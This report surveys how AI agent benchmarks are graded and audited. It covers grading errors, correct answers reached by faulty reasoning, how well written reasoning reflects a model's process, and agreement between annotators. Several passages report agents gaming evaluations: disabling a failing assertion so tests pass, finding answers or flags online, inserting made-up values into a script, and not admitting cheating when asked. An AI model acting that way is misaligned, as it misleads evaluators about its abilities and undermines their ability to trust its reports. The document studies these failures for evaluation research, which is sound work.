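- **Telecom:** The regrading program misread four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished and printed a result.

The banking scores probably became more accurate, while the telecom scores became useless. The percentages looked ordinary after both updates, so a reader would need to see the task-by-task changes to tell a correction from a new error.

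HAL also misreported some costs because its logging system counted some model calls twice. This exactly doubled the reported cost of 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked, while 46 were unaffected. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Such errors can change which agent looks like the best value, though they don't affect accuracy.

### Using an agent to look for faults

Manual audits are slow, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates of 13.2% in mathematics and 41.5% in medicine. In mathematics, most of the major faults were in the wording of the question rather than the grading.

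The 25.7% is based on faults the agent reported, whether or not they were confirmed. When people reviewed 56 of the major reports, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent also missed 7 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently.

When Wang and colleagues then removed the tasks flagged for major or minor faults, the average score on DABstep, the payments benchmark, rose by 12.8 percentage points. Only part of that rise may be credit that agents had wrongly lost, because faulty tasks may also be harder than average, and removing hard tasks raises scores even when every answer was scored correctly. Measuring the lost credit requires reading the agents' answers to the flagged tasks.

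### What benchmark papers leave out

Readers can rarely detect these errors from a paper because papers omit much of the evaluation set-up. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

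One audit rated the papers for eight agent benchmarks and four older language model tests on how fully they disclosed five items: the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each item was scored as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, while GAIA and SWE-bench each scored 0.20.

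None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents. None identified the exact software environment either, so someone repeating the test later could unknowingly use a different one.

The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that another reader could reasonably change several ratings. Their own table shows that the agent papers' average would fall slightly, to 0.36, without the harness category, although they suggest that this category pulls the average down because it doesn't apply to the older tests.

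Better disclosure would help people reproduce results, but even a perfect rating wouldn't have revealed HAL's missing grades, because none of the five categories covers the share of runs that were graded. Liu recommends publishing that share next to every score. If HAL had listed Generalist's accuracy as 0.30 with only 51% of episodes graded, readers would have known not to compare it with Tool-Calling's.

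## Can a run pass and still be wrong?

An agent can give the correct answer after a run that doesn't support it, and a scorer that compares only answers will pass the run. The agent may have guessed, which works half the time on a yes-or-no question. Two errors may have cancelled each other out. The model may have memorised the answer during training, or the agent may have found it on a website that hosts the benchmark. In software tasks, code can pass every test and still be unusable.

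### Errors that cancel

Suppose the task is to find the sum of the squares of the two roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A trace might go like this:

1. The roots add up to 5.
2. Their product is −6.
3. The sum of the squares equals the square of the sum plus twice the product.
4. The answer is 25 + 2 × (−6) = 13.

The answer is right, because the roots are 2 and 3, and 4 + 9 = 13. But the product in line 2 should be 6, and line 3 should subtract twice the product instead of adding it. Correcting only one of these mistakes would give 37, so exact match gives full credit to a run with both mistakes but none to a run with just one.

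The form of the question can also hide an error. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution arrives at a probability of 9/20 when the correct value is 7/22. The question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 for both fractions. Asking for the sum makes the answer a whole number, which is easy to score, but it also lets a wrong fraction pass.

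### How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

Mang and colleagues collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. The solutions came from a small version of the Qwen3 model, which the researchers had trained by rewarding only correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the solutions and drafted a list of ways bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students with advanced training in mathematics then judged the solutions themselves and revised the list.

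The published human verdicts cover 403 correct answers from this model. The students judged the reasoning behind 152 of them (38%) to be unsound. The breakdown by type covers 131 cases:

| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every n | 21 |
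| Miracle step | Writes down the correct value after confused or invalid steps | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

In the coincidences and miracle steps, the written work doesn't lead to the answer. These make up a third of the table and about a tenth of the 403 correct answers. Most of the other faults are gaps in rigour. A solution that doesn't rule out x = 0 is missing a line that a proof needs, but its method will often work on the next problem too. The 38% is a reasonable estimate of how many solutions would lose marks as proofs, but it overestimates how many were right by luck.

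Mang and colleagues trained a second model, rewarding it for reasoning that satisfied a marking scheme written for each problem. Across the two models, harder problems produced more unsound solutions. The reasoning was unsound for 14% of correct answers on MATH-500, the easiest of the four sets, and for between 41% and 53% on the others. By Gemini's count, the second model made 71% fewer miracle steps, the crudest jumps in reasoning, than the first. The students still judged the reasoning unsound for 33% of its correct answers, so the new reward did not remove most of the unsound reasoning.

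Gemini was a stricter judge than the students. It flagged 185 of the first model's 403 correct answers, and the students agreed with 144 of those flags, so figures that rely on Gemini alone probably overstate the problem somewhat.

A model is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck when it gets many attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the first model produced at least one solution that Gemini rated as sound on 26.7% of the problems. The share with at least one correct answer was 31 percentage points higher.

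To investigate the miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers and jumped to them when its derivation failed. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because 64 answers give the model many chances to be right and a problem's wording may narrow the range of plausible answers. But the test does show that the model could often reach the right answer without its usual working.

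Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning, and gave them to four leading 2025 models. Human annotators found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions, because the researchers picked ones that invite faulty reasoning. o4-mini's rate may also be high because the model wrote so little that the annotators sometimes couldn't follow its method. A physics study found errors behind 24 of 154 correct answers, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics.

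### Shortcuts in agents' logs

An agent with web access may be able to look up the benchmark, so it doesn't need to have memorised it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* collected 21,730 agent runs and used Docent to inspect 2,184 of them, from four benchmarks. Docent has a language model, in this case GPT-5, search transcripts for a described behaviour.

On AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the open web, the team found eight cases in which an agent came across the official answer, either in the benchmark's own data set on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The team describes three of these cases, and in two of them the agent carried on without using the answer.

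Other shortcuts were less obvious. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to run a paper's original code, one agent guessed the results from prior knowledge, and another inserted made-up values into a script that wouldn't run. A third needed a chart's axis label and read it from the source code without running anything. Reading the source probably gives the right label, but it doesn't show that the agent can get the code to run.

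Many successful runs also violated the task's instructions. GPT-5 flagged 45% of the successful AssistantBench runs for this, for instance when an agent stated that a bar had wheelchair access without checking any source.

People read samples of the flags to check them. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench and 94% of 36 on τ-bench. On CORE-Bench, they agreed with all 31 flags for agents checking their own work. None of these samples tested the flags for cheating. The team also didn't measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have required reading many long transcripts in full. The eight AssistantBench cases are useful as examples, but they don't provide a rate.

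CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had people confirm every successful case of cheating that it reported in December 2025. The numbers were small:

- On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. In one, an assertion (a built-in check) was failing, and the agent simply disabled it.
- On the same tasks, o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the software in which someone had already fixed the bug.
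- On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved challenges three times by finding a flag or walkthrough online, and o3 did so once.

CAISI notes that its search tool may have missed some cases. It also found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones.

More recent models still try to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts by every model it checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, whose work CAISI cites, found that more capable models generally cheated more. The findings may differ because the researchers had made their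 tasks impossible to solve honestly.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

An agent can also pass every test without cheating and still leave someone with work to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Research Update* in August 2025 that compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether it still needed work. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests that would score its code.

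The agent passed the tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none ready to merge into the project. Eleven of these had failed the tests, so only the four that passed are direct evidence of whether passing code is usable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. One of the four also didn't correctly do what the task asked.

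METR estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. This estimate is rough, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. None of the four submissions was usable, but such a small sample is consistent with a true rate of usable submissions of up to about 60%.

METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), supports the main finding. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests still would not have been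 merged, and the agents' scores were 24 points lower than under automatic scoring.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because of their style. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually get feedback and revise. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

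A maintainer can also accept a change that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 AI-written changes that projects had accepted because they were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine had no significant benefit or made things worse.

### Should these runs lose credit?

One side of the dispute holds that a benchmark measures outcomes. Someone who asks an agent for a figure wants the right figure, and there may be many good ways to find it. Mialon and colleagues left traces out of GAIA's scoring partly for this reason. The same argument applies to imperfect code. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* points out that "mergeable" is a vague standard, and that code a large project would reject can still speed up work on a one-person project.

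The other side points out that people read benchmark scores as evidence of what an agent can do on new tasks. AISI warns that a model may seem to have a capability when it has instead exploited the task or its environment. This side has the better argument for most benchmarks, because their creators already have the answers and nobody needs the agent's.

Whether a flaw should lose the agent its point depends on whether the same approach would work on another task. Mang and colleagues give an example in which it wouldn't. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid only one of the three moves for each round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Two rounds always return a point to its original position, so the model still reached the correct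 answer, (−7, −1). With four rounds, the correct answer would have been the same, but the model's method would have given (−7, 3).

Changing a detail of the question is a good test of whether an agent was lucky. Running the same question again can expose a guess, but it won't expose a memorised answer or a faulty method that happens to work on that question.

Looking up the benchmark's answer is a clearer case, because a new task won't have an answer online. Evaluators still differ in how they handle such runs. FrontierCode, a test of whether agents can write mergeable code, gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. METR excluded the runs in which its agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub.

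The score depends on how passes that used a shortcut are counted. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, ten of them by finding the answer online. Keeping those passes gives 70%. Counting them as failures gives 60%, which assumes that the agent would have failed all ten without the shortcut. Leaving them out gives 60 out of 90, or 67%, which assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest. Rerunning the ten tasks with the source blocked is better than any of these, because it measures how the agent does without the shortcut.

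AssistantBench's instructions prohibit guessing, but correct guesses still earn credit. The HAL team found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the correct information, because it wasn't sure it had enough. Scoring outcomes alone penalizes that caution and rewards agents that ignore the instructions.

For gaps in reasoning, it makes more sense to leave the answer score unchanged and separately report the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. That way, a strict annotator's view of what counts as a complete proof doesn't change the main result.

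### Written reasoning may not show how the model got its answer

Any judgement about reasoning depends on what the model wrote, which may differ from how it reached the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether models that use the hint mention it in their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 comparison of 12 open-weight models in which the measured faithfulness of their reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

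Another method uses probes, which predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it is still writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. The model had apparently settled on an answer and kept writing as if it were still working it out. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut the text on these questions by up to 80%, with similar accuracy.

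On difficult science questions, the saving was at most 30%, which suggests that the model needed more of its written reasoning to reach an answer. The model also backtracked or had sudden insights almost only in responses where the probes detected a large change in its expected answer. This fits other evidence, summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task. Traces of hard problems may therefore be more trustworthy than traces of easy ones.

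Tool calls are firmer evidence than the model's explanations because the harness records them regardless of what the model writes. If an agent opened the benchmark's data set, that should appear in the log. AISI found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked, so someone looking for shortcuts should read the commands as well as the explanations.

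A long reasoning task may have no tool calls to check. A reader can still judge whether the written argument is sound, but the model may have written it after settling on an answer. A miracle step, where the correct answer appears without a derivation, is also ambiguous because the model may have recalled the answer or done a valid calculation without writing it down.

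## Do people who read the same trace agree?

Two people who read the same trace may judge it differently, because they have to interpret it. How often they disagree depends largely on what they are asked to judge. Readers who have a reference answer nearly always agree on whether the agent's answer matches it, but they agree much less often on which step of a long run went wrong, or why.

### Cohen's kappa

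The simplest measure of agreement is the share of traces that two readers label the same way. But two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes, and they would agree very often if both used one label for nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share that chance would produce, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

For a yes-or-no question, *p*ₑ is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of traces to which the first and second readers say yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

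Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 traces and each flags 4 as faulty, but never the same ones. They agree on the 92 traces that neither flagged. By chance they would agree on 92.32% of traces (0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.9232)/(1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04.

That looks absurd next to 92% agreement, and statisticians call it the kappa paradox. Here is how the result changes if the two reviewers still flag 4 traces each but some of the flags coincide:

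| Traces that both reviewers flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 94% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 |

Each shared flag adds two points to raw agreement and about 0.26 to kappa, so when labels are rare, a single trace can make a study look much better or worse. The paradox disappears when labels are common. If each reviewer had flagged half of the traces and they had agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

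Whether 92% agreement or a kappa of −0.04 is the better description depends on what the labels are for. If a benchmark team wants to know how many traces are faulty, both reviewers give the same estimate, 4%. If the team wants to know which traces to rescore, the reviewers are no help, because they flagged entirely different ones. Some alternatives to kappa hide this problem. PABAK, which assumes that chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%, would give these two reviewers 0.84. Publishing the four counts behind these statistics is safer: traces flagged by both reviewers, by neither, by only the first, and by only the second.

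### Rare flaws in reasoning about audio

The same effect appears in real data. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated written reasoning about audio clips to train a model, and had twelve graduate students check a sample. Two students independently judged each of 96 pairs of traces.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trace cite a written description of the clip? | 97% | −0.01 |
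| Is the reasoning valid? | 94% | −0.03 |
| Does the second trace correct the mistake in the first? | 88% | −0.06 |
| Does the trace mention sounds that are not in the clip? | 79% | 0.21 |
| Which of the two traces reasons better? | 50% | −0.09 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the low values of the first three kappas to skewed labels and rely on raw agreement instead. That is reasonable for their main claim, that flaws of these kinds are rare. But the kappas also help show whether readers flagged the same traces, which raw agreement alone doesn't. Two readers who flag equally often and never flag the same item would have a kappa of −0.03 at 94% agreement and −0.06 at 88%, exactly the published values. So it is likely that no two readers called the same trace's reasoning invalid. The students' labels are good evidence that invalid reasoning was uncommon in the sample, but they don't reliably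 identify which traces had it.

Invented sounds were more common. At least one reader flagged them in 26% of the traces, but both readers flagged them in only 5%.

In the last row, neither answer was rare, and kappa is lowest because the students disagreed as often as they agreed. A kappa near zero can therefore come from a rare label or from real disagreement, and readers need the raw agreement to tell which.

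### Did the agent complete the task?

For agent runs, the easiest judgement is whether the agent did what the task required. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether computer-use agents can recover from their own mistakes. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the runs, marking each checklist item as passed or failed and citing the steps that supported each mark. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. Agreement on full completion, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.88.

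For two of the three agents, those figures for agreement between two people are identical to the ones the paper gives elsewhere for agreement between people and a model judge, so one table may repeat the other by mistake. The third agent's kappa, 0.86, is not duplicated.

People agree less on disputed cases. In Dong and colleagues' audit of computer-use agents, for example, the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59.

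Correctness is also hard to judge when the subject is difficult and the reader has no reference answer. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians answered each of 319 medical exam questions and evaluated GPT-4's response without seeing the answer key. The researchers deliberately picked hard questions, and GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong according to the key. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet individual clinicians matched the key on only 51% to 59% of their questions. On 97 questions, neither clinician matched it. The clinicians or the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ.

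Readers' expectations may also affect their verdicts. Before the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%. This is only weak evidence, because the others' agreement didn't change and these questions were different from the earlier ones.

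### Does the reasoning contain an error?

People have more room to disagree about the reasoning when the answer is correct. Recchia and colleagues gave annotators with programming expertise 648 programs, each with a model-written argument that had the correct conclusion about whether the program worked. The annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments, just under half.

For surgery, the researchers published how often two experts objected to the same sentence. A surgical resident and a general practitioner checked 2,383 sentences from model-written arguments for anything illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. Both accepted 1,306 sentences, both objected to 598, and only one objected to the other 479. They therefore agreed on 80% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.58, depending on how the single objections split between them. Both figures may be slightly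 too high, because the resident could see the general practitioner's conclusions on five of the 55 questions.

The published rate of faulty reasoning would depend heavily on how a study handled those 479 sentences. The rate would be 25% if a sentence counted as flawed only when both experts objected, and 45% if one objection were enough. Recchia and colleagues labelled the disputed sentences ambiguous, which seems better than forcing a verdict. A study that reports how often correct answers have faulty reasoning should also state its rule for settling such disagreements, because the choice between a strict and a lenient rule can change the rate by more than the difference between most models.

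### Where did the run first go wrong?

People who debug agents usually want the earliest step that caused the failure and that the agent never repaired. Finding it means following a mistake back through everything that depended on it. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, did this for coding agents by starting at the failing test and asking at each stage which earlier decision had led there. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) covers teams of agents, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, used much longer runs on tasks from travel planning to software repair. In all three, the annotators chose a step independently:

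| Study | Annotators | Runs | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yao and colleagues | The paper's authors, with the reference solution | Coding tasks, 20 to 44 steps on average, depending on the agent program | Kappa 0.73, on a random 15% of runs |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Three people who build and debug multi-agent systems | Failed runs by several agent teams | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 |
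| Zhang and colleagues | 22 computer-science students | Mixed tasks, 156 steps on average | Same step in 40.3% of 310 pairs |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters. Two people rarely pick the same step of a long run by chance, so either score should be close to the raw share of runs on which they agreed. *TrajAudit* (2026), another study of coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.78 on the same kind of judgement.

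The students in the last row agreed far less than the others. Their runs were several times longer than the coding runs, and they were a larger and less specialised group than researchers applying a definition from their own paper. The studies don't separate these causes, but in a long run two readers can choose steps that are far apart. Counting choices up to five steps apart as agreement raised the students' agreement only to 50.3%, and in 38.1% of pairs the two chosen steps were more than 20 apart.

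Readers can differ by a few steps when one mistake spans several steps, as in one of the travel-planning runs. The agent recorded several places to stay and treated each nightly price as the total for two nights. It made this mistake from step 73 to step 77, all in a single output. The official label is step 73, where the mistake first appears, but the agent entered the property it finally chose at step 74, so a reader could reasonably pick either. Two readers who are more than 20 steps apart have more likely blamed different mistakes.

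Zhang and colleagues' automatic method found the exact reference step in 24.1% of the runs, but even two students agreed with each other only 40.3% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the students. The method was scored against the final labels, which should be more consistent than any one student's because two experts settled disagreements before publication.

Published labels can suggest more agreement than the annotators initially had. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, three annotators discussed each case until they agreed, so the final labels are unanimous. The alpha of 0.64 was measured before that discussion, so it better indicates how hard the question was.

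### What kind of error was it, and what caused it?

When readers must also name the type of error, overlapping categories become a problem. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent runs for testing whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour. Each unsafe run also has three finer labels, for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. Five of the researchers audited the whole set and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 runs, but they changed 165 of the finer labels, spread over 129 of the 497 unsafe runs.

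Three graduate students then independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. On average, their labels matched the audited ones 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, 84.7% for the harm and 67.3% for the type of failure, which has 14 categories. Li, Luo and colleagues attribute the lower figure to categories that are close in meaning.

These percentages measure how often each student matched the official label, not how often the students agreed with one another. For the type of failure, one student matched the label on 35 of the 50 runs and another on 30. Those two could have agreed with each other on as few as 15 runs, or on as many as 45 if they often differed from the official label in the same way.

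Annotators also seem to agree less on the type of error than on its location. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labeled each run. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) for the critical step was 0.91 in customer-service runs and 0.674 in longer, code-heavy ones, but their agreement on the error's category was only "fair" in both. Model-written drafts helped produce the labels in both this study and *Failure as a Process* (2026), where kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, so neither measures independent agreement.

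Finding the cause of a failure can be easier than finding the step where it occurred if there are few possible causes. Zhang and colleagues' students agreed on which agent was responsible, such as the planner or the one that books hotels, in 66.1% of pairs. The alpha in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* was 0.72 for the responsible agent, also higher than for the step. However, knowing which agent was responsible is less useful for repairing it than knowing which of its decisions was wrong.

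Some studies measure agreement only on whether an agent completed its task, but also draw conclusions about why it failed, which is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues report kappas only for task completion. Their finding that planning and perception caused 57.3% of failures depends on the students' labels for error type, and they don't report agreement on those labels.

### One set of traces, two questions

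Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, asked people an easy question and a hard one about the same traces. The study began as an attempt to measure a mistake that Beesetty calls Compositional Collapse, in which a model identifies a detail that the problem requires, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it.

Twelve models attempted school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Of their 2,316 graded answers, 1,546 were wrong. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every answer and quoted any evidence of collapse, drift (a sound start followed by an error that spreads) or broken formatting. Anything else went into a fourth category.

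Half of the wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift together. To give each answer a single label, the scoring program tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. When it tested collapse first, collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models, and when it tested drift first, drift was the most common in eleven of them. Across all six possible orders, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, with the same answers and the same evidence from the inspector. Allowing several labels per answer avoids this problem.

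Beesetty then had a native speaker of each language read a sample of 179 traces. The readers saw the question, the reference answer and the model's output, but not the inspector's verdict. The readers and the inspector agreed on whether the answer was correct with a kappa of 0.932. They disagreed on four traces, all because the text was cut off.

For the 142 answers that the readers judged wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

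| | Reader: collapse | Reader: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Inspector: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

The inspector and the readers gave the same verdict on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. The inspector found collapse in 66.2% of the answers and the readers found it in 36.6%, so chance alone would produce 45.7% agreement. Kappa is 0.093. Both labels were common and raw agreement was also low, so rare labels don't explain the low kappa.

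Beesetty tested whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently or the inspector was applying it differently from people. A second native speaker of each language judged the same 142 answers without seeing the first reader's labels. The second readers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two sets of readers had a kappa of 0.659, while neither set exceeded 0.094 with the inspector. Counting every unclear answer as collapse would lower the human figure to 0.467, which is still far higher. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, and the inspector was applying it differently.

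The model had disagreed with the readers mostly because of its prompt. Beesetty gave the same model the readers' instructions word for word and had it judge the answers again. On the 106 answers with clear labels from everyone, its kappa with the second readers rose from 0.147 to 0.636, almost as high as the kappa between the two sets of people. The model's new labels hardly agreed with its earlier ones (kappa 0.197).

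The original prompt differed from the readers' instructions in four ways. It counted details the model had invented as well as those it had noticed, asked for evidence of every kind of failure, gave no example, and told the inspector to judge against the reference answer. The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

This is a small study of one category on eight kinds of school problem, with one reader per language in each round. Beesetty was the first reader for Telugu. Still, the gap between 0.094 and 0.659 is too large to attribute to a few unusual readers. It also shows why one human check of a model judge isn't enough, because with only the first readers, one would naturally have concluded that collapse was too subjective to measure.

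### When raters share a mistake

Agreement measures whether people give the same label, and they can all give the same wrong one. For example, in the English version of one problem in Beesetty's sample, a character's dogs each have 13 puppies with spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots, which changes the correct percentage of spotted puppies from 89% to 11%, but the reference answer stayed at 89%.

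No model scored a point on the problems with this fault in either language. Most of the Bengali and Chinese responses reasoned their way to 11%, the right answer to the question as translated. The readers and the inspector had the same faulty reference, so they marked these responses wrong. Such responses make up as many as 32 of the 142 answers the first readers rejected. The kappa of 0.932 on correctness therefore reflects a good deal of agreement on incorrect marks.

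On the harder question, the inspector found collapse in 27 of the 32 answers, while the two sets of readers found it in 4 and 8. Beesetty investigated the difference and discovered the missing words. Without the affected round of problems, the inspector's overall collapse rate was 56.5% and the readers' was 48.2%, much closer than in the full sample.

Raters who share instructions can also share a mistake. Both sets of native speakers saw the same worked example of collapse, and Beesetty notes that it may have led them all to read the category narrowly. Two models can share a bias too. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.348 with the inspector but at most 0.090 with either set of readers. A team that checked its judge only against another model would have found some support for labels that people didn't reproduce.

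Experts also disagree. For 32 of the programs in FindTheFlaws, the two annotators either disagreed about whether the program worked or agreed with each other but contradicted the original label. Recchia and colleagues had a university lecturer in computer science settle all of these cases. If they had treated agreement between the annotators as proof, they would not have sent the lecturer the cases where both contradicted the label.

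Continuing an agent's run from a corrected step can test annotators' judgments without relying on agreement between them. For *TrajAudit*, annotators wrote a corrected version of the step they had blamed, without looking at the reference solution, and let the agent continue from there. If the run then succeeds, the original step probably contributed to the failure, although correcting another step might have worked too. If the run fails again, the annotators may still have been right, because a second mistake later in the run could have caused the new failure.

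## Does it help a checker to see the reference answer or a model's draft?

Reading traces is slow and checkers often disagree, so benchmark teams tend to help them, for example by showing them the reference answer or a model's draft labels. Either can make a checker more accurate, but can also lead several checkers to the same mistake, which then looks like agreement.

### Labelling 237 physics solutions

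*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study led by physicists at Durham University, tests the effect of the reference answer most directly, although its checkers were models. The researchers took 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. These were all the text-only physics questions that had an exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

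The researchers used nine questions in a pilot and dropped 11 more that were inconsistent or had more than one defensible answer. One of the dropped questions, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. The researchers used a corrected reference answer for 14 of the 79 remaining questions.

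GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered all 79 questions in numbered steps, which produced 237 traces. Each trace received one label for whether the final answer was correct and another for the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. A false statement counted as an error even if the model later corrected it or never used it, but trying and abandoning an approach or leaving out a proof did not.

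In the pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs agreed on 93.0% of verdicts about the answer and 85.9% of verdicts about whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. The pilot form also asked how coherent each trace was, but 92% of the ratings were the same, so the researchers dropped the question.

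For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two models debated every trace. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 argued against them and Claude replied. Claude then saw labels GPT-5.5 had produced on its own and gave a final verdict. The lead author settled disagreements between the physicists and the debate without knowing which labels came from which.

The debate's verdicts matched the physicists' on 95.6% of the answers and on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the traces. When both verdicts included a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices.

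### The 24 correct answers with an error behind them

In the final labels, 130 traces were clean and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 reached the correct answer but contained an error, and they make up about 16% of the 154 traces with correct answers.

Most of these errors were harmless. In eight traces, the model corrected the error or made it while exploring an approach it didn't use. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that left the result unchanged. Only two of the 24 traces had no valid argument for their answer.

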